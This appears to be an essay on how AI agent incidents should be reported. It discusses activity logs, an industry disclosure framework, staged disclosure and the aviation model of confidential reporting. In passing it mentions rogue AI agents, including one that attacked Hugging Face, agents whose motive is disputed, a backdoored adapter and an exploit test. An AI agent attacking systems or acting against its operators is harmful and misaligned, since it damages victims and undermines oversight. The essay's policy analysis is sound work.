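Faster reports won't help investigators much if the reports omit the evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting relies largely on public information, which excludes sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request.

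The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group whose more than 120 members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting a framework called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would require participating companies to disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Because these requirements would apply only to participants, companies with the most to hide could avoid them by not joining.

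The legal analysis on Mondaq suggests a test that any organisation can run before an incident. Staff pick one important task that an agent performs and try to reconstruct it from records alone: the agent's instructions and limits, the model and settings, the credentials, the outside systems it contacted and the approvals it needed. They also check which records someone could edit and which would still exist after 90 days. The advice firm could run this test on one of the assistant's payments in an afternoon.

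### Speed, verification and the aviation model

Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". A victim needs to replace stolen passwords and save its logs within days. Other organisations may be exposed to the same fault, and a regulator that receives several early reports can notice that the incidents are connected.

Early reports are often incomplete or wrong. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model that had attacked it when it first disclosed the incident, and OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive conflicts with what outside researchers later found. Lonas accepts that the right delay before disclosure depends on the type of incident and on how long the company needs to fix the vulnerability.

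Disclosing in stages, as with the backdoored adapter, would remove much of this conflict. On the first day, a developer can send the victim the addresses, accounts and times involved without knowing why the agent acted. A regulator can accept a preliminary report, as the AI Act already allows. The public account of the cause can wait until someone has tested it, provided there is a deadline. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, likewise told IT Brew that companies may need to contact their software's users before going public.

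Experience in other industries suggests that some incident reporting should be mandatory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in health care led to missed incidents and to data that analysts couldn't compare. In transport, investigative boards establish root causes, and regulators base safety measures on their findings. In cybersecurity, the US government has been moving from voluntary standards toward mandatory reporting in selected areas.

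Aviation combines mandatory reporting with protected voluntary reporting. An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report near misses and mistakes confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA isn't the regulator, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the regulator generally won't impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

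An AI version could take reports from individual engineers. Anyone at OpenAI who disagreed with the June 2026 advice to let the ExploitGym test continue could then have told a neutral body. If that body had similar reports from other developers, it might have recognised a pattern.

Parts of the aviation reporting model would be hard to apply to AI. Thousands of similar flights take place each day, so a report without names rarely identifies the crew. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a description of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would identify the company within hours. The aviation scheme also protects people from the regulator's penalties but doesn't stop victims from suing the airline. Under a similar scheme, an AI developer's lawyers would still have reason to discourage reports. People who report incidents would need protection from their employer as well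 as from the government.
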